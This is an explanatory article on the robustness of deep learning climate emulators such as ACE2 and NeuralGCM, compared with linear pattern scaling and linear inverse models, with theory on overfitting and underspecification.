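# Are deep learning climate emulators robust? The evidence, and the comparison with linear statistical emulators

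## What climate emulators are and what robustness means

A climate emulator is a fast statistical or machine-learned model that approximates a slow, physics-based climate model or the observed climate record. Many older emulators are linear, meaning that they multiply a few inputs by fixed numbers estimated from data. Since the late 2010s, research groups have also built emulators from deep neural networks, which have up to hundreds of millions of adjustable parameters and can represent far more complicated relationships. The best of these networks reproduce the climate of recent decades with small errors. It is less clear whether they are robust, meaning that they stay accurate, and for the right reasons, when the climate, the inputs or the training changes. Much of an emulator's usefulness depends on its robustness, because people often want to use it for conditions that nobody has observed.

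### Why physics-based models are expensive

A physics-based climate model divides the atmosphere and ocean into a grid of boxes and solves equations for fluid motion, radiation and other processes in each box. It predicts the weather over one short interval after another until it has covered decades or centuries (Henn, *Introducing AIMIP*, 2026). The averages and extremes of all that simulated weather are its climate. The intervals have to be short, so long simulations take many steps. For example, the ocean model GFDL OM4 advances 15 minutes at a time (Beucler, Neelin and colleagues, *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate*, a 2026 review) and needs about 3.5 million steps to simulate a century.

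Researchers also need more than one run, because nobody knows future emissions and because the climate is chaotic. *The impact of internal variability on benchmarking deep learning climate emulators* (Lütjens, Ferrari and colleagues, 2024) estimates that five runs of a single 250-year emission pathway, using a German model on a 100 km grid, would cost about 325,000 US dollars at cloud computing prices. Each run would occupy 106 computers, each with 36 processor cores, for 400 hours. Modelling centres therefore run their full models for only a handful of pathways, and anyone who wants a different one needs an emulator.

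According to Henn, AI models can run simulations comparable to those of physics-based models with up to a thousand times less computing. Most of the saving comes from taking fewer, longer time steps. Beucler and colleagues compared the reported speeds of emulators and physics-based models on the same type of processor, and the emulators looked much faster for a given grid. Most of that gap disappeared after they accounted for the emulators' longer time steps.

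Schmidt, Benson and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Machine Learning Emulators Best Support Climate Science?*, write that the computing time emulators save could be used for large sets of simulations, better estimates of uncertainty, samples of rare extremes, and projections for new emission pathways. So far few scientists have used emulators in these ways. Of 60 papers that had cited ACE2, a prominent atmosphere emulator, by June 2026, Schmidt and colleagues found two that used it in a concrete application. They attribute part of this reluctance to a lack of trust, since the assumptions behind emulators and the limits of their robustness are often poorly understood.

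### Data, scenarios and error

Emulators learn either from the output of a physics-based model or from a reanalysis, which reconstructs past weather by combining observations with a weather model. Physics-based model output can include climates that have not happened yet, but it carries the model's own errors. Most atmosphere emulators train on the ERA5 reanalysis, which reaches back to 1940. ERA5 stays close to observations for quantities such as temperature and wind. Its precipitation and radiation are less reliable because observations do not constrain them directly, as Watt-Meyer, Henn and colleagues (2024) note in *ACE2*.

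Developers use training data to adjust the network's parameters, validation data to choose between versions, and separate test data for a final check, because a network can score well on examples it has already seen and still fail on new ones. For the ERA5 version of ACE2, Watt-Meyer and colleagues trained on 1940–1995, 2011–2019 and 2021–2022, validated on 1996–2000, and tested on 2001–2010 and 2020. Those test years fall between training years, so their climate is similar to that of the training data. Testing on a decade after the training period is harder, and testing on a different emission scenario can be harder still.

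The standard scenarios are the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways, or SSPs, which run from 2015 to 2100. The first number in a scenario's name refers to a storyline about society, and the second is the approximate extra heating of the planet in 2100, in watts per square metre. SSP1-2.6 assumes deep emission cuts, while SSP5-8.5 assumes heavy and growing fossil fuel use. An emulator trained on both has to interpolate when tested on SSP2-4.5, but one trained only on the milder scenarios has to extrapolate when tested on SSP5-8.5.

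The usual measure of accuracy is the root-mean-square error, or RMSE. For n predictions pᵢ and true values yᵢ it is

RMSE = √( (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)² ).

Squaring makes large errors count for more. Errors of 1, 1 and 4 °C average 2 °C, but their RMSE is about 2.4 °C. For global maps, scientists weight each grid cell by its area, because cells on a latitude–longitude grid shrink towards the poles.

The "true value" is itself hard to pin down, because climate fluctuates from year to year and decade to decade even without any change in greenhouse gases. No emulator can predict these fluctuations, called internal variability, far ahead from emissions alone. To reduce their effect, scientists run a physics-based model several times from slightly different starting points and average the results. If there are only a few runs, some of the fluctuations remain in the average, and an emulator can score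 worse for failing to predict them.

### The kinds of emulator

Some emulators predict yearly climate directly from emissions, without simulating weather. ClimateBench, a public benchmark, tests this using output from the Norwegian climate model NorESM2. For each year, the emulator receives global figures for cumulative carbon dioxide emissions and for methane emissions, along with maps of sulphur dioxide and soot emissions. It returns maps of average temperature, the gap between daily high and low temperatures, average precipitation and heavy precipitation. The deep learning emulator that recurs in this literature is ClimaX, a network with about 100 million parameters introduced in *ClimaX* (2023). According to *ClimateSet* (2023), ClimaX's developers first trained it on output from many climate models, then kept part of the trained network and adapted (fine-tuned) it to ClimateBench. Linear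 pattern scaling, which predicts local change as a fixed multiple of global mean warming, can also perform this task.

Other emulators predict natural variations in the ocean months ahead. The emulator in *Feature importance in a deep learning climate emulator* (Xu, Luo and colleagues, 2021) takes 36 months of North Atlantic surface temperature and predicts the temperature map one, six or nine months later. ORCA-DL, a more recent network, works in monthly steps and covers the top 300 metres of the ocean. Beucler and colleagues report skill about a year ahead and preliminary signs of skill over decades.

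ACE2, from the Allen Institute for AI, emulates the atmosphere step by step. *Benchmarking atmospheric circulation variability in an AI emulator, ACE2* (2025) writes the step as

x(t + 6 hours) = N(x(t), b(t), θ),

where x is the state of the atmosphere, b the outside conditions, N the network and θ its parameters, of which ACE2 has 450 million. The outside conditions include sunlight, carbon dioxide and sea surface temperature. The user supplies the last of these from observations or another model, and the literature speaks of a prescribed ocean temperature. Feeding each output back in as the next input produces a long simulation, or rollout. Watt-Meyer and colleagues trained ACE2 to predict only two steps ahead and then ran it for 81 years, which is about 118,000 steps. It simulates some 1,500 years in a day.

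NeuralGCM, from Google Research, is a hybrid model that combines a conventional solver for the equations of large-scale air motion with a single neural network that represents everything the solver leaves out. The solver is differentiable, meaning that a computer can calculate how each parameter of the network affects the final forecast, so the developers could train the network while it ran inside the solver.

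A more cautious approach keeps an existing climate model and replaces one part of it. Clouds and turbulence are much smaller than a grid box 100 km wide, so physics-based models approximate their combined effect with simplified formulas called parameterisations. A neural network can replace such a formula. ICON-A-MLe, a version of the atmosphere model ICON-A, blends a conventional scheme for convection (the rising of warm, moist air) with a learned one, weighting them according to the learned scheme's confidence estimate. The learned scheme was trained on data from a different climate model, E3SM.

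Finally, cBottle, from the chip company NVIDIA, is a diffusion model, like many image generators. It turns random noise into a plausible snapshot of global weather for a given pattern of ocean temperature. Each snapshot is independent of the last. For the AI Model Intercomparison Project (AIMIP), a joint test of eight emulators, NVIDIA's team correlated the noise between successive snapshots to make the weather change smoothly. Henn, Bretherton and colleagues (2026) caution in *AIMIP Phase 1* that such smooth changes do not necessarily follow the atmosphere's real dynamics.

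### The claim of 2021

Xu and colleagues opened their ocean temperature study by arguing that linear statistical emulators were robust because they were interpretable and parsimonious. A scientist could see how such an emulator made its prediction, and it had few parameters to go wrong. For deep neural networks, they wrote, "such robustness cannot be assumed", even though networks with far more parameters than training examples often do well on new data. They considered a climate emulator's task easier than a general-purpose image classifier's, because climate data are less diverse, of higher quality and better controlled. But they also noted that the climate is chaotic and couples processes on very different scales, which creates other ways for an emulator to fail.

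These statements are the study's motivation, not its findings. The experiment examined which inputs one deep network relied on, so it provides evidence about deep networks, but the superiority of linear emulators remains an assumption. The study also doesn't define robustness. The closest it comes is a remark that equates "more robust" with "understandable, trustworthy and controllable". A model can be easy to understand and still wrong about a warmer climate, so it matters which kind of robustness is meant.

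### Five senses of robustness

One sense of robustness concerns how an emulator responds to small changes in its input. If the sea surface temperature given to a North Atlantic predictor is wrong by a tenth of a degree in one patch, the forecast should barely change. A step-by-step atmosphere emulator should respond differently because the real atmosphere is chaotic. A tiny disturbance today should lead to quite different weather in a few weeks but leave the long-term averages unchanged. Beucler and colleagues note that models trained on reanalysis can have a "muted or absent butterfly effect", so that disturbances fail to grow as they should. An emulator with this defect would look robust in a test that only checked whether small disturbances stayed small.

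Another concerns distribution shift, a difference between the data an emulator was trained on and the data it is used on. An emulator trained on 1979–2014 and run for the 2050s has to simulate summers hotter than any in its training set. *No Epoch Like the Present* (Stanley-Clamp, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) says of this shift that "in climate modelling, it is the problem itself", whereas in most machine learning it is a special case. The paper compared temperature, moisture, pressure-level height and rainfall in ERA5 for 1979–1988 with later periods, and the evidence of a shift grew stronger the later the period.

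An emulator can also be robust to retraining, meaning that its predictions change little when it is trained again on the same data. Training starts from random parameter values, set by a number called the seed, so a new seed gives a different network even when the data are the same. Two copies might agree about the past but disagree about rainfall in the Sahel in 2080, in which case at least one is wrong for reasons unrelated to climate. Watt-Meyer and colleagues trained four copies of ACE2 on output from the atmosphere model SHiELD. Three tracked year-to-year changes in global temperature and moisture about equally well, and the fourth did much worse.

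In a long rollout, each step inherits the errors of the one before. An emulator can therefore forecast the next few days well but dry out the atmosphere or crash after forty simulated years. About a third of the simulations with the first NeuralGCM became unstable before they reached 30 years. Stanley-Clamp and colleagues call the ability to avoid such failures "stability" and reserve "robustness" for performance under distribution shift. They regard stability as well developed and robustness as the more fundamental challenge. Errors do not accumulate in this way for ClimaX on ClimateBench or for cBottle, because neither builds a long simulation out of short steps.

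The last sense of robustness is responding to the right causes. Carbon dioxide and ocean temperature have risen together since 1940, so a network that receives both can predict warming over land from either one. Its error stays low as long as they keep rising together. If it has misjudged their separate effects, errors appear when one changes without the other. *Benchmarking AIMIP models over the satellite era* (Baxter, Rucker and colleagues, 2026) examines physics-based models in which the ocean warmed as observed while greenhouse gases and other outside influences stayed at preindustrial levels. Land still warmed by 0.60 °C over 34 years, compared with 0.90 °C when those influences changed too. Warm oceans heat the land through the air, so an emulator that responds to the right causes should also show most of the warming when only the ocean warms.

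### Passing one test and failing another

An emulator can be robust in some of these senses and not in others. ACE2.5-ERA5, a successor to ACE2, is robust over long runs and to retraining, but it does not correctly represent what causes warming. In *Stochastic climate emulation at reduced cost with ACE2.5-ERA5*, McGibbon, Arcomano and colleagues (2026) ran it for 1,000 years under a repeating present-day seasonal cycle, and the total water in its atmosphere drifted by less than 0.2%. They also trained it with four different seeds and got four emulators of similar quality. But when they held carbon dioxide at its 1940 level and let the ocean warm as observed, the global warming trend for 1980–2019 fell to roughly half of the trend in ERA5, a drop they consider too large to be physical. They conclude that the network uses carbon dioxide as a shortcut for warming over land.

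NeuralGCM has roughly the opposite record. Its first version was prone to instability, and Baxter and colleagues still hold the global average surface pressure constant to keep it running. But of the emulators they examined, its land warming in response to a warmer ocean was closest to that of physics-based models.

Even within one sense of robustness, the result can depend on the test. ACE2-SOM, which joins ACE2 to a simple ocean model, was trained on settled climates at one, two and four times present-day carbon dioxide. Beucler and colleagues report that it reproduced the settled climate at three times the present level, which was not in its training data, including the change in extreme rainfall. When carbon dioxide was quadrupled abruptly, however, its atmosphere reached the fully warmed state within about 90 days. This violated conservation of energy and put the atmosphere far ahead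 of the ocean, which was still warming slowly.

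## Why linear emulators were trusted, and where they fail

Xu and colleagues wrote that interpretability and parsimony "ensured" the robustness of the older, linear emulators. That is a strong claim, but we can check it because linear emulators are simple enough to work through by hand. The two kinds that matter most here are linear pattern scaling and the linear inverse model, which forecasts natural fluctuations such as El Niño months ahead.

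### Linear pattern scaling

Pattern scaling dates from 1990. The version that Lütjens and colleagues use has two steps. The first fits a straight line between cumulative carbon dioxide emissions E and global mean warming T:

T = wE + b.

The second fits a separate line for each grid cell i, between global warming and the local change y:

yᵢ = wᵢT + bᵢ.

Both steps use ordinary least squares, which picks the slope and intercept that minimize the sum of squared errors over the training years. The local variable can be temperature, precipitation or any other yearly quantity.

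Suppose, for example, that the first line rises by 0.45 °C for every 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide and has no intercept. A pathway that emits 4,000 billion tonnes then gives 1.8 °C of global warming. If a cell in Siberia has a slope of 1.6 and an intercept of 0.1 °C, its predicted warming is 1.6 × 1.8 + 0.1, or about 3.0 °C. An ocean cell with a slope of 0.7 and no intercept warms by about 1.3 °C. On the 96 by 144 grid of ClimateBench, two numbers per cell make 27,648 parameters, but each local prediction depends on only a few of them.

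It isn't obvious that local warming should stay in a fixed ratio to global warming. Giani, Fiore and colleagues (2024), in *Origin and Limits of Invariant Warming Patterns in Climate Models*, explain it with an energy budget for each place:

C dT/dt = P F(t) + λT.

Here T is the local warming, C is the local heat capacity, F is the global average forcing (the extra heating), and P is the local share of it. The negative number λ describes how much more heat the place loses for each degree it warms. If the forcing grows exponentially, every place warms exponentially at the same rate. Places with a large heat capacity warm less, but the ratio of their warming to the global average stays constant. This is also true if heat spreads between places by diffusion.

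Most of the standard scenarios come close to meeting these conditions. Giani and colleagues averaged the results of many climate models for SSP1-1.9 and SSP5-8.5, the lowest and highest emission scenarios they examined. Warming over land, the tropical ocean and the ice-free Southern Ocean each kept nearly the same ratio to global warming in both scenarios. This gives a physical reason to expect that pattern scaling fitted to one of the standard scenarios will work for another, at least for temperature.

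### The linear inverse model

A linear inverse model starts by compressing maps into a few recurring spatial patterns. Nadiga (2021), in *Reservoir Computing as a Tool for Climate Predictability Studies*, built one for North Atlantic surface temperature. Nadiga is also an author of the 2021 study by Xu and colleagues, and both studies used the same climate simulation. Four patterns accounted for about half of the variance and thirty for about 95%. The strengths of these patterns in a given month form a list of numbers, x(t), and the forecast for a time τ later is

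x(t + τ) = G(τ) x(t), with G(τ) = C(τ) C(0)⁻¹.

The matrix C(0) holds the covariances between the pattern strengths in the same month, and C(τ) holds the covariances between the strengths in one month and those a time τ later. With a single variable, G is the correlation between its present and future values. If that correlation is 0.8 over three months, the model forecasts that an anomaly of 1 °C will shrink to 0.8 °C in that time. The model treats whatever G doesn't predict as random noise.

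The eigenvalues of G determine whether the model is stable. An eigenvector is a combination of patterns that keeps its shape from one step to the next, while its size is multiplied by its eigenvalue. If every eigenvalue has an absolute value below 1, all anomalies eventually die away. If even one has an absolute value above 1, some forecasts grow without limit.

Even a stable model can amplify an anomaly for a while. For example, a two-variable model whose matrix G has rows (0.8, 1) and (0, 0.6) has eigenvalues 0.8 and 0.6, so every anomaly eventually decays. But an anomaly that starts at (0, 1), with size 1, becomes (1, 0.6), then (1.4, 0.36), then (1.48, 0.22), reaching size 1.5 before it shrinks. *Beyond optimal disturbances* (2023), a paper on fluid flow, explains why this happens. The starting anomaly is the sum of patterns that largely cancel each other at first but later stop cancelling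 because they decay at different rates. This requires eigenvectors that are not at right angles.

Penland and Sardeshmukh (1995) argued in *The optimal growth of tropical sea surface temperature anomalies* that El Niño develops in this way. They fitted a linear inverse model to observations of the tropical Indian and Pacific Oceans from 1950 to 1990. The model was stable, and El Niño grew in it through the interaction of at least three patterns. Each pattern faded within 4 to 8 months alone, but together they could produce growth for up to 18 months. A small error in the starting temperatures could grow in the same way if it resembled the right pattern, so a stable model's forecast can still be sensitive to its inputs. Scientists can calculate the starting pattern that grows most, which is the leading eigenvector of GᵀG, where Gᵀ is G with its rows and columns swapped. According to Penland's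 *The Multiple Scales of El Niño*, this pattern appears 6 to 8 months before a mature El Niño.

These models were also trusted because they forecast well. The model in Penland and Magorian (1993), *Prediction of Niño 3 sea-surface temperature anomalies using linear inverse modeling*, had a typical error of about 0.5 °C when forecasting nine months ahead in the eastern tropical Pacific, where El Niño anomalies are usually 1 to 3 °C. Its predictions were similar whether the inputs covered the tropical Pacific alone or all the tropical oceans. Newman and Sardeshmukh (2017) found in *Are we near the limit of tropical SST predictability?* that a linear inverse model forecast tropical ocean temperature about as well as a combination of eight physics-based models.

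### What interpretability and parsimony provide

The coefficients of a linear emulator are easy to interpret. In pattern scaling, a slope of 1.6 for a grid cell in Siberia means that the cell warms by 1.6 °C for each degree of global warming. A scientist can check these slopes against known physics, and would be suspicious of a map on which the oceans warmed faster than the continents. The coefficients also give the emulator's response to any change in the input. Raising global warming by 0.1 °C raises the prediction for the Siberian cell by 0.16 °C, whatever the starting climate. A deep network's response can depend on the starting climate, so it has to be measured from more than one.

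Linear regression also comes with a formula for its error. Suppose there are n training years with global warming x₁ to xₙ and average x̄, and the local values scatter around the fitted line with standard deviation s. The standard error of the predicted mean climate at a new level of warming x₀ is

SE = s √( 1/n + (x₀ − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² ).

The second term grows with distance from the average of the training data, because a small error in the slope causes a larger prediction error further out. With 100 training years spread evenly between 0 and 2 °C of global warming and a scatter of 0.5 °C, the standard error is 0.05 °C at 1 °C, the middle of the range, and 0.26 °C at 4 °C. For the weather of a single year, the formula has an extra 1 under the square root.

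This formula assumes that errors in different years are independent, but warm and cold spells often last for several years, so the real uncertainty is larger. More importantly, the formula covers uncertainty about the slope but not the possibility that the relationship bends beyond the training data.

Giani and colleagues built a simple Arctic model in which melting sea ice exposes dark water that absorbs more sunlight, a feedback that strengthens as warming continues. The ratio of Arctic to global warming stayed almost constant for most of the 250-year simulation and then rose considerably. By the end, a fixed pattern fitted to the whole simulation was wrong by more than 5 °C. Someone who had only the earlier part of the simulation would have seen a nearly straight line and calculated a narrow error bar.

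Scientists can check the assumptions of linear inverse models more directly. If the linear description is right, G for six months equals G for three months multiplied by itself, so forecasts should be equally accurate whichever time lag was used to estimate the model. Penland reports that El Niño passes this test, while the Lorenz system, a standard three-equation example of chaos, fails it. Nadiga compared the model's actual errors with a formula for the errors it would have if the ocean were linear. The actual errors were larger, which showed that North Atlantic temperature behaves somewhat nonlinearly.

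All this makes a linear emulator's failures easier to find and explain than a deep network's, but it doesn't prevent them, so "ensured" is too strong.

### Overshoot, aerosols and precipitation

In an overshoot scenario, emissions push global warming past a target and later cuts bring it back down. Pattern scaling handles this poorly because it doesn't account for past climate conditions. Giani and colleagues demonstrated this using an idealised planet with three equal regions. Land stored as much heat as 10 metres of water, the low-latitude ocean as much as 150 metres, and the high-latitude ocean as much as 1,500 metres. The forcing peaked in year 200 and fell to half its peak by year 250.

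Global warming passed 2 °C once on the way up and once on the way down. The high-latitude ocean had warmed by 0.5 °C the first time and by 1.5 °C the second, because it was still absorbing heat. Pattern scaling gave 0.8 °C both times. More training data could not have fixed this, because an emulator whose only input is global warming has to give the same answer whenever global warming is the same.

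A similar error appears if the forcing levels off. In the three-region model, the high-latitude ocean warms by about 0.4 times the global average while the forcing grows exponentially with a time constant of 50 years. If the forcing then stays constant for long enough, the ratio rises to about 1.4. A pattern learned during the growth phase would show this ocean warming the least, although it eventually warms the most. *Understanding pattern scaling errors across a range of emissions pathways* (Wells, Jackson and colleagues, 2023) likewise found an irreducible error that limits pattern scaling for scenarios with strong emission cuts.

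Aerosols, such as the sulphate particles from burning coal, cause a different problem because they cool the regions around their sources most, and those sources move as some countries clean up their air and others industrialise. Global mean temperature doesn't show where the particles are. Giani and colleagues simulated two regions whose aerosol cooling grew at different rates but reached the same strength after 250 years. A fixed pattern gave the wrong temperature for both. In *A theoretical framework to understand sources of error in Earth System Model emulation*, Womack, Flierl and colleagues (2026) fitted pattern scaling to a full climate model's output for the historical period and applied it to SSP3-7.0. In 2050, the errors due to aerosols appeared over India and Southeast Asia.

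Precipitation is harder to emulate than temperature because its relationship with global warming is often nonlinear. In simulations that Lütjens and colleagues plotted for Southeast Asia, local temperature followed global temperature closely, but rainfall had a more complicated relationship with it. Rainfall also fluctuates more from year to year, which makes the relationship harder to see. Even so, pattern scaling is competitive with deep networks on rainfall benchmarks.

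### Response functions and the 2026 comparison

Response functions address the memory problem and are still linear. A response function R(s) describes how much warming remains s years after a brief pulse of forcing. Adding up the effects of all past forcing gives the present temperature:

T(t) = ∫₀ᵗ R(s) F(t − s) ds.

R falls quickly over land, but over the deep ocean it has a tail that lasts for centuries. A place can therefore have different temperatures at the same level of global warming, as happens in an overshoot.

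Womack and colleagues compared pattern scaling, three ways of finding a response function, and two methods that estimate a matrix for advancing the climate by one time step. The last two are close relatives of the linear inverse model, with forcing added. Full climate models are too complicated for isolating one cause of error, so they tested the emulators on four very simple systems:

- three connected regions, similar to those of Giani and colleagues, to test memory;
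- an atmosphere above an ocean, with the ocean's temperature hidden from the emulator;
- the three regions again, with random fluctuations of 0.117 °C, a typical size in climate models;
- a modified Lorenz system, which is chaotic and weakly nonlinear.

Each system went through four scenarios, in which the forcing jumped, grew exponentially, grew and levelled off, or rose and fell sharply. In most tests, Womack and colleagues trained an emulator on one scenario and tested it on the other three. They measured the error as a percentage of the average value of the quantity being predicted.

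| Technique | How it works | Main weaknesses in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern scaling | Multiplies global warming, or the forcing, by a fixed pattern | Memory; highest error in the first three systems |
| Fluctuation–dissipation | Finds the response function by giving the system a small push in many runs | Needs very many runs in the chaotic system |
| Deconvolution | Works backwards from an existing simulation to the response function | Noise; training on exponential growth |
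| Modal fitting | Fits the response function as a sum of decaying exponentials | Hidden ocean; training on exponential growth |
| Dynamic mode decomposition | Estimates a matrix that advances the system by one step | Hidden ocean; noise |
| Extended dynamic mode decomposition | Does the same, with extra inputs such as powers of each variable | Hidden ocean; noise |

In the three-region system, the fluctuation–dissipation method had errors of 0.50% to 1.29% across the four scenarios. Dynamic mode decomposition also did well, with errors of at most 5.8%. But its errors rose by several orders of magnitude in some cases when the ocean was hidden, because it assumes that its inputs describe the whole system. Deconvolution was less affected by the hidden ocean, since it only needs the overall response of the atmosphere. Noise was a bigger problem for deconvolution, and its error exceeded 10¹⁰ without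 a penalty on large coefficients.

Womack and colleagues also derived an equation for the error of pattern scaling after training on exponential growth. Two parts of this error remain no matter how much training data is used. One arises because pattern scaling predicts the wrong final pattern when the forcing levels off, and the other comes from the delay between forcing and response.

According to the study's abstract, response functions did better than the other techniques in every scenario, but the detailed results are more mixed. Deconvolution and modal fitting both did poorly after training on exponential growth. In that scenario everything warms at the same rate, which makes pattern scaling accurate but leaves little information in the training data about which parts of the system are slow. Training on an abrupt jump worked much better, because the fast and slow responses appear one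 after the other.

The choice of systems also favoured response functions. Three of the four systems are exactly linear, so a response function found by perturbing them is correct apart from numerical error. In the fourth, which is chaotic, an estimate from 5,000 runs differed from one based on 50,000 runs by 166%, and an estimate from 500 runs differed by 546%. Few modelling centres could run a full climate model even 500 times. The comparison is therefore good evidence about which assumptions cause each emulator to fail, but weaker evidence about how the emulators would rank on the real climate.

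It also provides little evidence about deep learning, because Womack and colleagues left out networks such as NeuralGCM. They considered these networks too unstable for climate prediction, but the 1,000-year simulation with ACE2.5-ERA5 has since weakened that reason.

### Short records and many inputs

The standard linear inverse model assumes that anomalies follow a bell curve, so a strong warm event is exactly as likely as an equally strong cold one. In the real Pacific, the strongest El Niño events are larger than the strongest La Niña events. In *Beyond Gaussian Assumptions*, Lien and Ando (2025) set out to remove the model's symmetry by adding squares and products of the variables to the equations, and the new model reproduced the observed asymmetry. But it was no longer guaranteed to be stable. Values in some fitted versions could grow without limit, so Lien and Ando provided for an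 artificial barrier that pushes the simulation back.

A purely linear model can also produce forecasts that grow without limit if the training record is short. Nadiga trained linear inverse models on segments of a little over ten years, using thirty patterns, and some had eigenvalues that correspond to growth. Nadiga discarded a forecast if any pattern grew beyond ten times its normal variation. In a related experiment, this rule removed more than half of the forecasts from models trained on the shortest period. Scientists usually avoid the problem by keeping fewer patterns or smoothing the data, so they have to notice it and choose a remedy.

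Nadiga compared these models with reservoir computing, a type of neural network in which most connections are random and training adjusts only the output layer. With centuries of data, the network was slightly more accurate. With about ten years of data and thirty patterns, it was much more accurate, even though Nadiga had discarded the worst linear forecasts. By Nadiga's count, the linear model had 465 parameters to estimate and the network about 6,900, so the emulator with fewer parameters was less robust here. Nadiga, who also co-authored the 2021 claim, published this study earlier that year. Part of the network's advantage may come from its training method, which penalised large coefficients, while the linear model had no such penalty. When both used only four patterns, they did about equally well.

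Having many inputs can make a linear model fragile even when it is stable and fits its training data well. Let the output be a weighted sum, f(x) = Σ wᵢxᵢ, and suppose that each input may change by at most ε. The output changes most if every input with a positive weight rises by ε and every input with a negative weight falls by ε. The largest possible change is therefore

max |Δf| = ε Σ |wᵢ|.

In a linear emulator with one input and a slope of 1.6, an input error of 0.01 °C changes the output by only 0.016 °C. The North Atlantic emulator of Xu and colleagues takes 36 maps of 70 by 125 cells each, or 315,000 inputs. A linear emulator with the same inputs and weights of size 0.001 would raise its forecast by 3.15 °C if every input changed by 0.01 °C in the direction that raises the forecast. Strongly correlated inputs can make the change even larger, because regression may give them large weights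 of opposite sign.

In 2015 Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy used this calculation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, a paper on image classifiers. Tiny changes to an image, chosen to mislead a network, could make it misclassify the image with high confidence. The paper argued that networks were vulnerable to these changes because they behaved too much like linear models with very many inputs. Many researchers had previously blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks.

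Nobody is likely to tamper with ocean temperatures in this way, and ordinary measurement errors mostly cancel out. In the imagined emulator, independent errors of about 0.01 °C in every input would typically change the forecast by less than 0.006 °C. But a change in how satellites measure the ocean, or global warming itself, can shift a whole region in the same direction, and the effects may not cancel. A uniform shift changes the forecast by the size of the shift times the sum of the weights, and that change may be small or close to the worst case. Pattern scaling avoids this danger because it has a single input, so a linear emulator with hundreds of thousands of inputs would not have the same protection.

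## Why fitting the data does not make a large network robust

Deep networks also have many inputs, and far more adjustable parameters than the linear emulators above. Xu and colleagues remarked that such networks often do well on new data, citing a well-known study of image classifiers. But the study's test images came from the same collection as its training images, so its results do not show how a network would do in a climate absent from the training data.

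### Memorisation and generalisation

A model is over-parameterised when it has enough adjustable parameters to fit its training data in many different ways. For example, only one straight line passes through two given points, but infinitely many parabolas do. They all have zero training error but disagree everywhere except at the two points.

It is hard to say how much data an emulator has to fit. Xu and colleagues trained on 1,280 samples, each with a target map of 8,750 cells, which makes about 11 million target values in total if we count the land cells. But each map is a 12-month average, so maps for successive months share eleven months of data, and neighbouring cells have similar temperatures. The training set therefore contains much less information than 11 million independent values would.

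An over-parameterised model can fit its training data perfectly and still predict new data well, although statisticians long expected such a model to fit the noise and predict badly. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) showed this with a network of about 1.65 million parameters, trained on 50,000 small photographs in ten classes. Without data augmentation or weight decay, two common safeguards against overfitting, the network correctly classified every training image and 86% of the test images. Using both safeguards raised the test score only to 89%.

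They then gave every training image a random label and trained the same network again. It still reached 100% accuracy on the training images, which it could only have done by memorising the labels. On test images it scored 9.8%, about the same as guessing. When only some of the labels were random, the networks fitted those too but also learned from the true labels, and test accuracy fell steadily as the share of random labels grew.

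A network with a perfect training score may therefore make good predictions or useless ones. Even when the labels are true, the score is little evidence of how well the network will predict new data. A simpler network with 1.74 million parameters also fitted all the training images, but it classified only 52% of the test images correctly.

The test score is more informative, but only about photographs of the same kind. Statistical learning theory, the mathematics of when a model's training error predicts its error on new data, assumes that old and new examples are independent draws from one fixed distribution. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, call this a substantial assumption about the uniformity of nature. It is reasonable for a shuffled collection of photographs, but it fails in a warming climate because the distribution shifts. Xu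 and colleagues took their training and validation data from a single simulation of the preindustrial climate, so even a perfect validation score would have been no evidence of how well their model predicts a warmer ocean.

### What theory has explained since

Theorists now have a good explanation of benign overfitting, in which a model fits noise and still predicts well. The clearest results are for linear regression. Suppose the inputs vary strongly in a few directions and very weakly in thousands of others. A model with more parameters than training examples can use the weak directions to absorb the noise in its training data. New examples barely vary in those directions, so the absorbed noise hardly affects the predictions. According to *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, a 2026 review, theorists have proved that the perfect fit with the smallest weights can be close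 to the best possible predictor, under explicit conditions on how the inputs vary.

Litman and Guo (2026), in *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*, give a similar explanation for deep networks. In their theory, some of the noise that a network fits ends up in directions that cannot affect any test prediction, and the randomness of training suppresses much of the rest. But their results about the expected error on new data require the examples to be exchangeable, meaning that swapping a new example with a training example would not change the statistics. Summer days from 1950 and 2080 do not meet this condition, because the climate changes between them.

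Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that none of this is special to networks. Linear models can also fit noise harmlessly, and they too can show double descent, in which test error falls, rises and then falls again as the model grows. Wilson explains both with an older kind of bound. With probability at least 1 − δ,

R ≤ R̂ + Δ √( (K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ).

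Here R is the expected error on new data, R̂ is the training error, Δ is the range of possible errors, n is the number of examples, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the model. If that program is 10,000 bits long, and the model has a million training examples and makes errors between 0 and 1, its expected error is at most 0.06 above its training error, with 95% confidence. The number of parameters does not appear in the bound, so a network with millions of parameters can have a similar guarantee if it compresses well.

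Sterkenburg and colleagues are less satisfied with explanations based on simplicity. The classical theorems link good generalisation to the simplicity of a whole class of models, and they know of no theorem that links it to the simplicity of an individual model. The length of a model's description depends on the language used to write it. Wilson's bound requires the language to be fixed before anyone sees the data, but the choice of language is then an assumption about the problem. This dispute matters less for climate emulators, because Wilson's R is also an average over data like the training data.

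### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on held-out data from the training domain. Those models may behave very differently on data from other domains, and the held-out score gives no reason to prefer one to another.

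One of their examples is an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the rate at which an infected person infects others and D is the average length of the illness. Early case counts reveal only this difference, not β and D separately. Growth of 10% a day is consistent with β = 0.3 and an illness of 5 days, or with β = 0.2 and an illness of 10 days. In the standard epidemic model, about 6% of the population is infected at the peak if the illness lasts 5 days, and about 15% if it lasts 10. Checking forecasts against more data from the early phase could not distinguish these two epidemics.

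D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in image classifiers. They trained one architecture 50 times with different random seeds. Every copy scored about 75.9% on ordinary test images, but their scores varied much more on some kinds of corrupted images.

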